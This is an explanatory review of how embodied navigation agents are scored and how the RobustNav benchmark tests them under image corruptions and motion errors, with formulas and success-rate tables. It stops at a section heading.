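# Robustness of embodied navigation agents to visual corruptions and environment changes

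## Navigation agents, their tasks and how success is scored

Embodied navigation is the problem of getting a physical or simulated robot to a goal inside a building with little more than its own sensors to guide it. Roboticists have worked on steering by camera since the 1980s, and for most of that time their systems built a geometric map and planned a path across it. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to do some or all of this work. A navigation agent is such a network together with any conventional software around it, and its policy is the rule that maps its observations so far to its next action.

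Researchers train and test most navigation agents in clean simulated homes. The camera image is sharp, a command to move 25 cm moves the robot very nearly 25 cm, and the furniture stays in place. Robustness is how well an agent keeps reaching its goals when conditions like these no longer hold.

A simulator such as RoboTHOR or Habitat provides a virtual home. It renders the robot's camera view, carries out each action, detects collisions and tracks the true distance to the goal. Habitat typically loads 3D scans of real buildings, while 3D artists made RoboTHOR's apartments. Some of those apartments also exist as physical rooms, so researchers can run the same test in software and on a robot, as Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues describe in *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020).

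### The tasks

By 2018, research groups were using so many incompatible versions of the navigation task that a working group met to agree on common definitions. Its report, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), says that an agent must declare that it has arrived by issuing a dedicated stop action, and that only its position at that moment counts. All the tasks below use this rule. Without it, an agent could wander until it happened to pass the goal and be scored as successful.

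In PointNav the goal is a coordinate, for example a spot 5 m north and 10 m east of the start. At every step the agent receives a colour image, a depth image or both, plus its position and heading relative to the start from a sensor called GPS+Compass. It has no map. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) gave its agents four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 0.2 m of the target. Since the position sensor is perfect, the agent always has the direction and straight-line distance to the goal, and needs vision only to get around obstacles. After 2.5 billion training steps (about 80 years at one step per second), the best agent failed roughly one validation episode in a thousand, and its routes came within 3% of the shortest possible.

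In ObjectNav, the agent must find any object of a given category, such as a television, instead of reaching a coordinate. It therefore has to search for the object and recognise it. Batra and colleagues recommended counting a stop as a success if the robot is within about 1 m of the object's surface and the object is visible, but challenge organisers interpreted "visible" differently. The 2020 RoboTHOR challenge required the object to be in the camera's view, while Habitat's accepted any spot from which the robot could have seen it by turning. Both added actions for tilting the camera up and down. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes RoboTHOR's targets as relatively small objects and Habitat's as typically larger ones. Because of these differences, scores from the two challenges are not comparable. In *ROBUSTNAV*, an early robustness benchmark, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman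 and colleagues (2021) gave their ObjectNav agents no position sensor. With clean colour images, those agents succeeded in 31% of episodes, compared with 99% for PointNav.

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent follows a route described in everyday language. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original dataset, Room-to-Room, which has 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. One instruction directs the agent upstairs, past a piano and through an archway to moose antlers on a wall. An episode counts as a success if the agent stops less than 3 m from the end of the route. A later dataset, *Room-Across-Room* (2020), has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

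In Room-to-Room, the agent jumps between panoramic photographs that lie 2.25 m apart on average, and a route takes four to six jumps. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, put the same instructions into continuous space, where the agent moves 0.25 m or turns 15° at a time and has no reading of its own position. An average route there took about 56 actions, and their best agent succeeded in 32% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings. The best success rates in idealised simulation have since risen above 85%, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

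Two VLN agents may follow the same instruction but differ in what they see and how they move. The agent in *ActiveVLN* (2025) has one forward-facing colour camera and moves by fixed steps and turns. The one in *NavJev* (2026) receives twelve colour-and-depth views covering the full circle and picks among candidate waypoints. A smear on the lens degrades the first agent's only view. For the second agent, it affects one view if the robot carries twelve cameras, or all twelve if the robot turns a single camera.

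### The agents

The PointNav agent of Wijmans and colleagues is a good example of an end-to-end policy, a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to actions. An image encoder (a convolutional network) compresses each image into a list of numbers. A recurrent network takes in those numbers, the previous action and the goal's position relative to the robot, and outputs a probability for each available action. The recurrent network's internal state carries over from one step to the next and is the agent's only memory.

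Training is by reinforcement learning: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The reward at each ordinary step was

$$r_t = -\Delta_t - 0.01$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the change in shortest-path distance to the goal, in metres. A 0.25 m step straight along the best route earns 0.24, and a turn on the spot costs 0.01. A bonus for an efficient success comes at the end. This reward requires the true shortest-path distance, which a simulator has and a robot in a strange house does not, so an agent cannot simply go on training this way after delivery. One more detail matters for robustness. The agent that Wijmans and colleagues labelled RGB-D in fact used only the depth channel, because earlier work had found that this performed best. No amount of blur in the colour image could have touched it.

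A modular system splits the job up. The ObjectNav system of Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, works like this:

1. An off-the-shelf object detector labels the pixels of the colour image.
2. The depth image places those labels in space, and the system projects them onto a top-down map with 5 cm cells, which records obstacles, explored area and one layer per object category.
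3. If the layer for the target category has any cell filled, that location becomes the destination. Otherwise a small learned network looks at the map and proposes where such an object is likely to be, with a fresh proposal every 25 steps.
4. A conventional path planner drives towards the destination and replans at every step.

On one set of scanned homes, this system succeeded in 54% of episodes, compared with 8% for a plain end-to-end agent and 16% for an end-to-end agent that also received the detector's output. All three trained on 10 million frames, 1/250 of the number Wijmans and colleagues used for PointNav, so the comparison is better evidence of how well each design learns from little experience than of the best performance it could reach.

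Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* that the map helps make a modular system robust, because camera images reach the decision-making part only through it. An engineer can therefore swap in a better detector without retraining the rest, whereas an end-to-end policy depends on images looking like those it trained on. But under step 3 above, one false detection that stays in the map is enough to send the robot to the wrong place.

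The newest agents use a large vision-language model, a network that has learned from very large collections of images and text and that generates text in response to both. Some make the model the whole policy. *Uni-NaVid* (2024) is of this type: the model takes in the video so far and the instruction, and generates the next actions. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, it produces an output $y$ piece by piece,

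$$p(y \mid o, I) = \prod_m p(y_m \mid y_{<m}, o, I)$$

where $o$ is the sequence of observations, $I$ the instruction and $y_{<m}$ everything generated so far. Others give the model a narrower job. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, tested both sorts, among them VLFM, which builds a map from depth and asks the vision-language model only to rank the unexplored edges of that map. Uni-NaVid has no map and no depth sensor. "Built on a vision-language model" therefore tells a reader less about an agent's likely weak points than the question of which sensor its decisions pass through.

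### The scores

Success rate is the share of episodes that end in success. With $N$ episodes, and $S_i$ equal to 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

SPL, which the 2018 working group proposed, also takes the route into account. If $\ell$ is the shortest walkable distance from start to goal and $p$ the length of the path the agent took, a single episode scores

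$$S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(\ell, p)}$$

where $S$ is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. SPL is the mean of these scores over all $N$ episodes.

If the shortest path is 5 m and the agent succeeds after travelling 8 m, the episode scores 5/8 = 0.625. If the agent fails, the episode scores 0, however close the agent came to the goal. A test with one such success and one failure would give an SR of 0.5 and an SPL of about 0.31. Different behaviour can produce the same SPL. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

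Batra and colleagues list several known defects of SPL, two of which bear directly on robustness tests. First, turning on the spot adds nothing to path length, so an agent that spins in front of a blurred doorway before getting through loses no SPL. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that pausing also goes unpenalised, and that the shortest path is often not the fastest for a robot that cannot turn sharply. Second, a run either meets the success threshold or fails, so small errors in movement can give nearly identical runs opposite results, which makes the average noisy. Motor drift of a few centimetres can matter a good deal under PointNav's 0.2 m threshold but hardly at all under VLN's 3 m threshold.

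Anderson, Wu and colleagues also reported an "oracle" success rate, which counts an attempt as successful if stopping at the point on the agent's path closest to the goal would have been a success. In unfamiliar buildings, their better agent had an ordinary success rate of 22% and an oracle rate of 28%, so some of its failures came from getting close enough to the goal but not stopping there.

Retention compares an agent with its own clean performance. If $m_0$ is a score (SR or SPL) under clean conditions and $m_k$ the same score under corruption $k$, retention is $m_k/m_0$, and Jiang and colleagues average it over a suite of $K$ corruptions:

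$$\text{Retention} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_k}{m_0}$$

Retention has to be reported with the absolute success rates, as two results from Chattopadhyay and colleagues show. Simulated dirt on the lens cut the success rate of a colour-only PointNav agent from 98.8% to 33.6%, a retention of 0.34. Low light cut the success rate of a colour-only ObjectNav agent from 31.1% to 10.8%, a retention of 0.35. The two agents are about equally fragile by retention, although the first lost 65 percentage points and the second lost 20.

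The ratio can also mislead for very strong and very weak agents. Jiang and colleagues give it a range of 0 to 1, but it can exceed 1. For example, a PointNav agent with a clean depth sensor did slightly better in low light than in normal light (99.5% against 98.5%). Krantz and colleagues' random agent succeeded only about 3% of the time, but its expected retention is 1 because it ignores its camera and image corruptions can't affect it.

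### What can change, and how errors accumulate

At each step the world is in some state $s_t$, which includes the robot's position. The camera turns that state into an observation $o_t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the action leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A visual corruption, such as mud on the lens, changes the observation but not the room, so the old route still works. A dynamics corruption changes the state that an action leads to, as when a worn wheel pulls the robot left. An environment change alters the room itself. If someone pushes a wardrobe across the doorway, the old route no longer works, even if the camera and motors work perfectly.

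Darkness can be either a visual corruption or an environment change, depending on its source. A filter that dims the finished image is a visual corruption, whereas switching off a lamp is an environment change because it moves shadows and highlights.

Ordinary tests already use buildings that the agent has never visited, which alone lowers its success rate. The better agent of Anderson, Wu and colleagues succeeded in 39% of episodes in buildings from its training set and 22% in new ones. A robustness test should therefore take its clean baseline in the same unfamiliar buildings as its corrupted runs. Otherwise, the measured effect of corruption will include losses caused by the new buildings.

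Unlike an image classifier's errors, a navigation agent's errors also change what it sees next. After a wrong turn, the agent gets a different next image, possibly one unlike anything in its training. As a toy model, suppose each step carries an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of completing $n$ steps without one is $0.99^n$, which is 95% for the five hops of a Room-to-Room route, 57% for the 56 actions of its continuous version, and 37% for 100 steps.

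Real agents do better than this because most mistakes are not fatal. If the agent can recover from nine in ten of them, its chance of completing 100 steps without a fatal mistake rises to about 90%. How easily it recovers depends on the task. After a wrong turn in PointNav, the position sensor still gives the direction of the goal. A VLN agent without such a sensor has more trouble recovering, since the rest of its instruction describes landmarks along a route it has left.

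An agent that learns only by copying perfect routes gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. Krantz and colleagues instead let their agents choose some of the actions during training, while an expert supplied the correct action at every step. Success in new buildings rose from 20% to 26% for the simpler of their two designs and from 23% to 27% for the other.

The toy model is too optimistic because it assumes errors are independent. Dirt stays on the lens for the whole episode, so an agent that misreads a doorway once may misread it each time it returns, and circle until it runs out of steps. An image classifier handles each picture separately, so one misreading doesn't affect the next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the same corruptions on an image classifier and on their navigation agents, and found that the most harmful corruptions differed between the two.

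## How RobustNav constructs its corrupted test scenes

RobustNav takes its method from image classification, which let Chattopadhyay and colleagues test a classifier and a navigation agent on the same corruptions. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) had introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers trained only on clean photographs then had to label the corrupted ones. In RobustNav, an agent similarly trains in apartments without corruptions, then tries to reach goals in other apartments while a program degrades its camera image, its movements or both.

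### Apartments and episodes

The RoboTHOR simulator contains 89 apartments (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020, *RoboTHOR*). RobustNav trains its agents in the 60 training apartments and tests them in the 15 validation apartments. It does not use the 14 that also exist as physical rooms.

The Allen Institute for AI, which built the simulator, lists 12 wall layouts for the training apartments and three different ones for the validation apartments, with five apartments per layout. The agents are therefore tested on new floor plans, but only three of them. Apartments with the same layout have completely different furniture and room assignments. Deitke and colleagues kept the object models in the physical apartments separate from those in the other 75, but they describe no such separation between training and validation. A validation apartment may well contain object models that the agent saw in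 training.

The test set has 1,100 PointNav episodes and 1,095 ObjectNav episodes, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues sort into difficulty bands by the length of the shortest path:

| Band | PointNav | ObjectNav |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 2.28 m | up to 1.50 m |
| Medium | 2.29–4.39 m | 1.51–3.78 m |
| Hard | 4.40–9.61 m | 3.79–9.00 m |

Each episode runs like this:

1. The simulator puts the agent at the episode's starting point and gives it a goal: a coordinate in PointNav, or one of 12 object categories (apple, mug, laptop, television and so on) in ObjectNav.
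2. The simulator renders a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, plus a depth image if the agent has that sensor. If the test calls for a visual corruption, the program alters the colour image before the agent receives it.
3. The agent picks an action. The simulator carries it out, with a dynamics corruption if the test calls for one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the agent stops or has used 300 steps.

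The longest PointNav route takes about 39 forward moves, so the 300-step limit leaves plenty of room for detours. ObjectNav takes more steps because the agent has to search. People whom Deitke and colleagues asked to find objects in the simulated apartments needed a median of 49.5 steps, compared with 22 for the shortest path.

Clean and corrupted runs use the same list of episodes, so a difference in score can't come from harder goals. The apartment is also the same in both, including the positions of the furniture, doors and target object, so RobustNav doesn't measure robustness to environment changes.

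Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran each test three times and, in their supplement, reported a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points for a clean colour-only ObjectNav agent. This matches the figure obtained by treating all 3,285 runs as independent. But the runs share 15 apartments and three floor plans, and the three repetitions repeat the evaluation, not the training. Results for different apartments, or for a second agent trained in the same way, could therefore differ by more than the error bars indicate.

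### The seven visual corruptions

Four of RobustNav's seven visual corruptions come from ImageNet-C: defocus blur, motion blur, speckle noise and spatter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added low lighting, a cracked lens and a narrower field of view.

**Speckle noise** imitates the grain that a camera sensor adds to an image. If $x$ is a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the altered value is

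$$x' = x + x\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

with a fresh random number $n$ for every pixel, and with any result below 0 or above 1 cut back to that limit. The noise grows with brightness. At $\sigma = 0.6$, a pale wall with brightness 0.8 gets a typical error of 0.48 before the cut, while a dark corner with brightness 0.1 gets 0.06 and a black pixel doesn't change at all.

**Defocus blur** imitates an out-of-focus lens by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so edges and small objects blend into their surroundings. **Motion blur** imitates a camera that shakes while the robot moves. It averages neighbouring pixels only along one line, which smears the image in that direction.

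**Spatter** imitates dirt or water on the lens. The ImageNet-C code generates a field of random noise, smooths it, and keeps only the highest peaks, which leaves irregular blobs. For mud, it then mixes the image $x$ with a brown colour $c$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,c$$

where the mask $m$ is close to 1 inside a blob and 0 outside it. This code draws a new pattern every time a program calls it. Real mud stays put. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe fixing the random pattern for the cracked lens but not for spatter, so the simulated dirt may jump about from one frame to the next. Jumping blobs would be easier on an agent with a memory, since it could see in one frame what a blob had hidden in the last.

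**Low lighting** simulates a dim room. The program converts the image from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (the brightness of the pixel's strongest colour), then lowers the value without changing the hue. **Camera crack** overlays an image of a crack on the frame. A fixed random seed for each of the 15 test apartments sets the crack's type and position, which makes the test repeatable. But each apartment always gets the same crack, so one can't tell from the scores whether a bad result in one apartment came from the crack or the floor plan.

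**Lower field of view** stands for a robot whose camera sees a narrower slice of the room than the one it trained with. The angle falls from 79° to 39.5°. At distance $d$, a camera with angle $\theta$ covers a width of

$$w = 2d\tan(\theta/2)$$

At a distance of 2 m, the original camera covers a width of 3.30 m and the narrow one covers 1.44 m, so halving the angle removes more than half of the view. The image is still 224 × 224 pixels, so everything left in it looks about 2.3 times as wide. An agent that has learned to estimate distance from apparent size will underestimate how far away every object is.

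### Severity levels

Cracks and the narrower view come in one strength. The other five corruptions have severity levels from 1 to 5, as in ImageNet-C. Chattopadhyay and colleagues refer readers to their code for the exact settings. YAMLE, a software package that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, gives these values for images of RobustNav's size:

| Severity | Speckle noise ($\sigma$) | Defocus blur (radius, pixels) | Motion blur (spread, pixels) | Spatter |
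|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | water |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 | water |
| 3 | 0.35 | 6 | 8 | water |
| 4 | 0.45 | 8 | 12 | mud |
| 5 | 0.60 | 10 | 15 | mud |

RobustNav's settings may differ from ImageNet-C's. For example, its defocus blur uses a bell-shaped (Gaussian) average, whereas ImageNet-C's averages over a disc. The ImageNet-C values still give a sense of scale. At severity 5, the disc is about 21 pixels across, nearly a tenth of the image's width.

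The numbers are labels and not measurements. Spatter changes from translucent water to opaque mud between levels 3 and 4, so the step from 3 to 4 is a different kind of change from the step from 2 to 3. And nothing guarantees that speckle noise at level 5 is as hard to cope with as blur at level 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images:

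$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the classifier's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A value of 0.8 means 20% fewer errors than AlexNet, however strong the corruption. The sum runs over all five severity levels, so the score covers both mild and severe corruption.

RobustNav (Chattopadhyay et al.) reports success rate and SPL separately for each corruption. Its main results use severity 5, with severity 3 in the supplement. Its best-known numbers therefore describe the worst condition in the benchmark, not the dirt or blur that a robot would meet on an ordinary day.

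### What a filter on the finished frame leaves out

All the visual corruptions except the narrower field of view, which depends on the camera's geometry, are image filters. The simulator renders an uncorrupted image of the scene, and the program then edits that image without using depth information.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that this produces images a real camera would be unlikely to take. When a camera slides sideways, a nearby chair smears across many pixels while the far wall hardly moves, but an ordinary motion-blur filter smears both equally. A badly focused lens usually keeps some range of distances sharp, whereas a defocus filter softens everything. A filter that dims the picture leaves every shadow where it was.

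Their alternative uses the depth of each pixel. For defocus, they cut the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer by its distance from the sharp region, and recombine the layers. For motion blur, they turn the image into a cloud of points in space, render it from several positions along the camera's path, and combine the results. For lighting, they place lamps in a 3D model of the room, which cast proper shadows. The method adds little computing time. Depth-aware defocus takes 0.87 seconds for 128 images, compared with 0.54 seconds for the flat version. A simulator already has the depth and the 3D model, so a navigation benchmark could use the same method.

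It is not clear how much this would change RobustNav's results, because Kar and colleagues mainly tested networks that estimate depth and surface orientation, not navigation agents. A flat blur could be harder for an agent than a realistic one because it leaves no part of the image sharp, or easier because it is uniform. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that images taken in poor light can contain noise, but RobustNav's low-lighting images have none unless the tester adds a second corruption. In later work, Jiang and colleagues darken the image unevenly, and other studies change the lights in the scene itself.

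Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the depth image clean throughout the main tests because they wanted to separate the colour camera's contribution from the depth sensor's, and because they were unsure how a fault such as motion blur should affect a depth reading. The choice makes sense for separating the two, but it means the RGB-D scores only show how well an agent copes with a bad colour camera when its depth images are clean. On a real robot, whatever shakes the colour camera also shakes the depth camera, so Jiang and colleagues later added depth faults.

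### The dynamics corruptions

RobustNav's agents move with some noise even in the clean condition. The simulated robot is modeled on the LoCoBot, an inexpensive wheeled robot, and Deitke and colleagues based the noise on hand measurements of how far a real LoCoBot strayed from its commands. In both training and testing, a forward move covers 0.25 m with a standard deviation of 0.005 m, and a turn covers 30° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. The dynamics corruptions cause much larger errors.

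*Constant motion bias* simulates a floor that is more slippery or more sticky than the one the robot trained on. At the start of each episode, RobustNav draws an offset of ±0.05, ±0.10 or ±0.15 m for forward moves, or ±5°, ±10° or ±15° for turns, and keeps it for the whole episode. With the largest offsets, a forward command moves the robot 0.10 m or 0.40 m, and a turn command rotates it by 15° or 45°.

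*Stochastic motion bias* simulates a home with patches of different flooring. RobustNav draws a new distance and angle at every step, with the usual averages of 0.25 m and 30° but standard deviations of 0.1 m and 10°, which are 20 times those used in training.

Movement errors in the same direction add up faster than errors that vary randomly. After 20 forward moves, which should cover 5 m, a constant error of 0.10 m per move puts the robot 2 m from where it should be. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 m partly cancel, so the typical error in total distance is $0.10 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ m. A PointNav agent can correct for both kinds of error because its position sensor gives its true position after every step. An ObjectNav agent in RobustNav has no such sensor and must notice from its images that it has moved too far.

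*Motion drift* makes the agent veer to one side by 10° whenever it moves forward. Each 0.25 m move takes it $0.25 \times \sin 10° \approx 0.043$ m off course. If the agent never corrected its heading, 20 moves would put it about 0.87 m to the side, enough to miss a doorway.

*Motor failure* disables either the left turn or the right turn for a whole episode. The task is still possible, because eleven right turns of 30° leave the robot facing the same way as one left turn. The extra turns use up some of the agent's 300 steps but don't lower its SPL, which ignores turning on the spot. So when an agent fails here, it is mostly because it hasn't found this workaround.

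Of these, the two motion biases imitate real conditions most loosely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used them because RoboTHOR could not give different parts of a floor different friction. In a real home, slippery kitchen tiles are slippery every time the robot crosses them, so an agent could learn to allow for that. RobustNav's errors at each step don't depend on the robot's location, so an agent can't learn where the floor is slippery. As a check, the benchmark also includes a more detailed noise model from PyRobot, an open-source robotics package, in which the robot slips sideways as well as drifting.

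The program can combine a visual corruption with a dynamics corruption, for example speckle noise with drift, or stack several visual ones.

### The agents under test

RobustNav's own agents have the end-to-end design described earlier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the details:

- **Image encoder.** A ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers per cell. Two small trainable layers compress these to 32 numbers per cell.
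- **Goal.** Another trainable layer converts the goal's distance and direction, or its object category, into 32 numbers. The network attaches them to every cell of the grid and compresses the result again.
- **Memory and decision.** The 1,568 numbers that remain go into a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network with a memory of 512 numbers. One output layer gives a probability for each action, and another estimates the reward still to come, which only training needs.

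The ResNet-18 is frozen, so navigation training doesn't change it. The layers after it learn to move the agent through homes, and they are trained only on features of clean images. The same network also served as the classifier in the comparison between the two kinds of task, so the different ranking of corruptions there can't be due to a different image encoder.

The agents use the actions described earlier, with each turn set to 30°, as is each camera tilt in ObjectNav. They are trained with DD-PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from Wijmans and colleagues that runs many simulators in parallel and limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Training lasts about 75 million steps for PointNav and 300 million for ObjectNav. Wijmans and colleagues trained for 2.5 billion steps, and the PointNav training here is 3% of that, so these agents are competent but far from the most thoroughly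 trained of their time.

The reward for an ordinary step is progress towards the goal in metres minus 0.01, as in Wijmans and colleagues' training. For the stop action, Chattopadhyay and colleagues give 10 if the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise. Over an episode, the distance terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the agent took. An agent that starts 5 m away and reaches the goal after 26 moves and turns collects roughly $5 - 0.26 + 10 = 14.74$. Fifty needless turns would reduce that total by only 0.5. Discounting gives the agent a much stronger incentive to hurry, because training multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a bonus of 10 that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 6.

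This reward doesn't depend on image quality, and all the training images are clean, so training doesn't push the agent to rely on visual features that survive blur or dirt.

### The calibration budget

Chattopadhyay and colleagues doubted that agents of the time could cope with an unfamiliar fault straight away, so they allow an agent to practise in the corrupted apartments for up to about 166,000 steps before the test. They compare this to giving a robot time to adjust when it arrives at a customer's house. During practice, the agent receives images and can observe what its actions do, but it gets no reward and isn't told whether it has reached a goal. Only the adaptation experiments include this practice, and the basic corruption tests score agents without it.

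RobustNav set the step budget for adaptation without rewards by retraining agents with rewards in the most damaging conditions and counting the steps they took to recover a reasonable share of their lost performance. Agents adapting without rewards get the same number of steps. An agent could fail to recover within this budget because its adaptation method is poor or because learning without rewards takes longer.

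The 166,000 steps are only 0.2% of training for PointNav and less than 0.06% for ObjectNav, but they would take a physical robot a long time. At one action per second, they come to about 46 hours of continuous driving, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the upper limit at 2.4 days, based on the LoCoBot's specifications. They say they deliberately started with a high number because even retraining with rewards was slow, and they expect the number to fall as agents improve.

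Agents practise in the same apartments where they are tested, so they may learn the rooms as well as the corruption. Before crediting an improvement to better handling of blur, researchers should also let an agent practise in the clean versions of those apartments and see whether its score rises there too.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

For a fair comparison on RobustNav, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask researchers not to train agents on any of the seven corruptions reserved for the test apartments. Training on muddy, blurred and speckled images would make it easy to do well, but the benchmark is meant to estimate how an agent will handle faults that its designers didn't foresee. The corruptions can only stand in for such faults if the agent hasn't encountered them in training.

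Evidence from image classification supports the rule. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which networks retrained on one type of blur did not become robust to other types. Success on a corruption seen in training may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to others. ImageNet-C has a similar rule, and researchers who break it must say so clearly.

Besides its 15 main corruptions, ImageNet-C has four extra ones that researchers may use while developing a model. Two of these, speckle noise and spatter, are also among RobustNav's seven corruptions. Tuning an image encoder on them follows ImageNet-C's rules, but it means those two corruptions are no longer new to an agent built on that encoder when it is tested on RobustNav.

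Data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training images, can also expose an agent to changes that resemble the test corruptions. Cropping an image and enlarging the rest has much the same effect as narrowing the field of view, and random changes of colour and brightness overlap with low lighting. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained one of their agents with random crops, shifts and colour changes, and they suspect that the crops and shifts explain why it improved most under the narrower field of view. A fair report of a robustness score should therefore list every alteration made to the training images, including routine ones.

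Nothing enforces the rule, since RobustNav publishes its corruptions, test episodes and code, and has no hidden test set. The team planned to add better friction, noisy depth and further checks against real robots, but the last recorded change to the public code was in September 2021.

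## How RobustNav's agents fail when images or motion are corrupted

In RobustNav's basic tests, which allow no practice beforehand, Chattopadhyay and colleagues scored four agents: for each task, one with colour images alone (RGB) and one with colour and depth images (RGB-D). Here are their success rates in percent, with severity set to 5 wherever a corruption has severity levels:

| Condition | PointNav RGB | PointNav RGB-D | ObjectNav RGB | ObjectNav RGB-D |
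|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Motion blur | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Low lighting | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Camera crack | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Defocus blur | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| Narrower view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Spatter | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| PyRobot noise | 96.0 | 95.5 | 32.5 | 36.4 |
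| Motion drift | 95.7 | 93.4 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Stochastic motion bias | 94.7 | 96.7 | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Constant motion bias | 92.8 | 93.4 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| Motor failure | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Defocus blur + drift | 74.3 | 95.5 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Speckle noise + drift | 64.4 | 94.4 | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| Spatter + drift | 32.9 | 95.5 | 6.9 | 19.5 |

Small differences in this table mean little. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged each test over three runs, the results differed from the figures above by up to 3 points for ObjectNav and 2 points for PointNav. For example, the RGB-D PointNav agent appears in the table to do better in low light than in normal light, but its three-run averages are 99.3% and 99.2%.

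### Camera faults and movement errors

Low light and motion blur only slightly reduce the colour-only PointNav agent's success rate, but defocus blur cuts it by about a quarter and spatter by two thirds. The effects are more even in ObjectNav, where every visual corruption lowers success from 31.1% to between 5.0% and 10.8%.

The two tasks differ more clearly under milder corruption. At severity 3, the colour-only PointNav agent still succeeds at least 89% of the time under low light, motion blur, defocus blur or speckle noise. The same four corruptions reduce ObjectNav success from 31.8% to between 15% and 22%, with blur cutting it by about half.

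Spatter is an exception. PointNav success is 38.4% at severity 3 and 34.6% at severity 5, so nearly all the harm is already present at severity 3. If RobustNav's spatter changes from water to mud between those levels, as ImageNet-C's does, water droplets that a person could see past harm this agent almost as much as mud does.

Most movement errors reduce success much less. PointNav agents, whose position sensor lets them correct such errors, still reach the goal in at least 92% of episodes under drift, either type of motion bias, or PyRobot noise. More surprisingly, the ObjectNav agents also lose little, though they have no such sensor. The colour-only agent succeeds in 29.7% to 32.5% of episodes under these errors, against 31.1% without them. ObjectNav agents probably don't need to know how far they have moved, because each new image shows where they are relative to the walls and furniture,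 and they can choose their next action from that.

Success rates do not show that corruption can also make an agent's successful routes longer. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average ratio of shortest path to actual path among successful episodes. For the colour-only PointNav agent, this ratio falls from 0.84 in clean conditions to 0.71 under PyRobot noise (67.8% SPL divided by a 96.0% success rate).

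Motor failure, in which the agent can no longer turn in one direction, cuts PointNav success to 20.6%, lower than any visual corruption does. The figure is the same with or without depth input, because seeing the room more clearly doesn't help an agent that has never learned to turn the long way round.

### Combined corruptions

A simple way to judge combinations is to ask what would happen if each corruption did its damage independently. Spatter leaves the colour-only PointNav agent with 34% of its clean success rate and drift leaves it with 97%, so the two together should leave

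$$98.8\% \times 0.34 \times 0.97 \approx 33\%$$

The measured figure is 32.9%. For speckle noise with stochastic motion bias, it is 62.7%, against a prediction of about 65%. So in PointNav, combining a camera fault with a small movement error does about as much harm as separate tests of each would suggest.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the extra loss from movement errors as more pronounced in ObjectNav, but their three-run averages support this only weakly. They tried six pairings of a visual corruption with drift or stochastic bias, and in three of them the colour-only agent scored slightly higher with both than with the visual corruption alone. Success rates were only 4% to 9%, which left little room for a further drop.

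Two camera faults together can reduce an agent's success far more than either does alone. PointNav success is 82.1% with a cracked lens and 95.7% with motion blur, so the expected rate with both is about 80%, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 26.0%. With a cracked lens and low light, success was 70.2%, compared with an expected 78%. They don't explain the large drop with motion blur. An agent with a cracked lens may rely on sharp edges in the undamaged parts of the image, which motion blur then removes. A robot with a cracked lens will also shake as it drives, blurring its images, and tests of one fault at a time would miss the combined effect.

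### Why image-recognition scores are a poor guide

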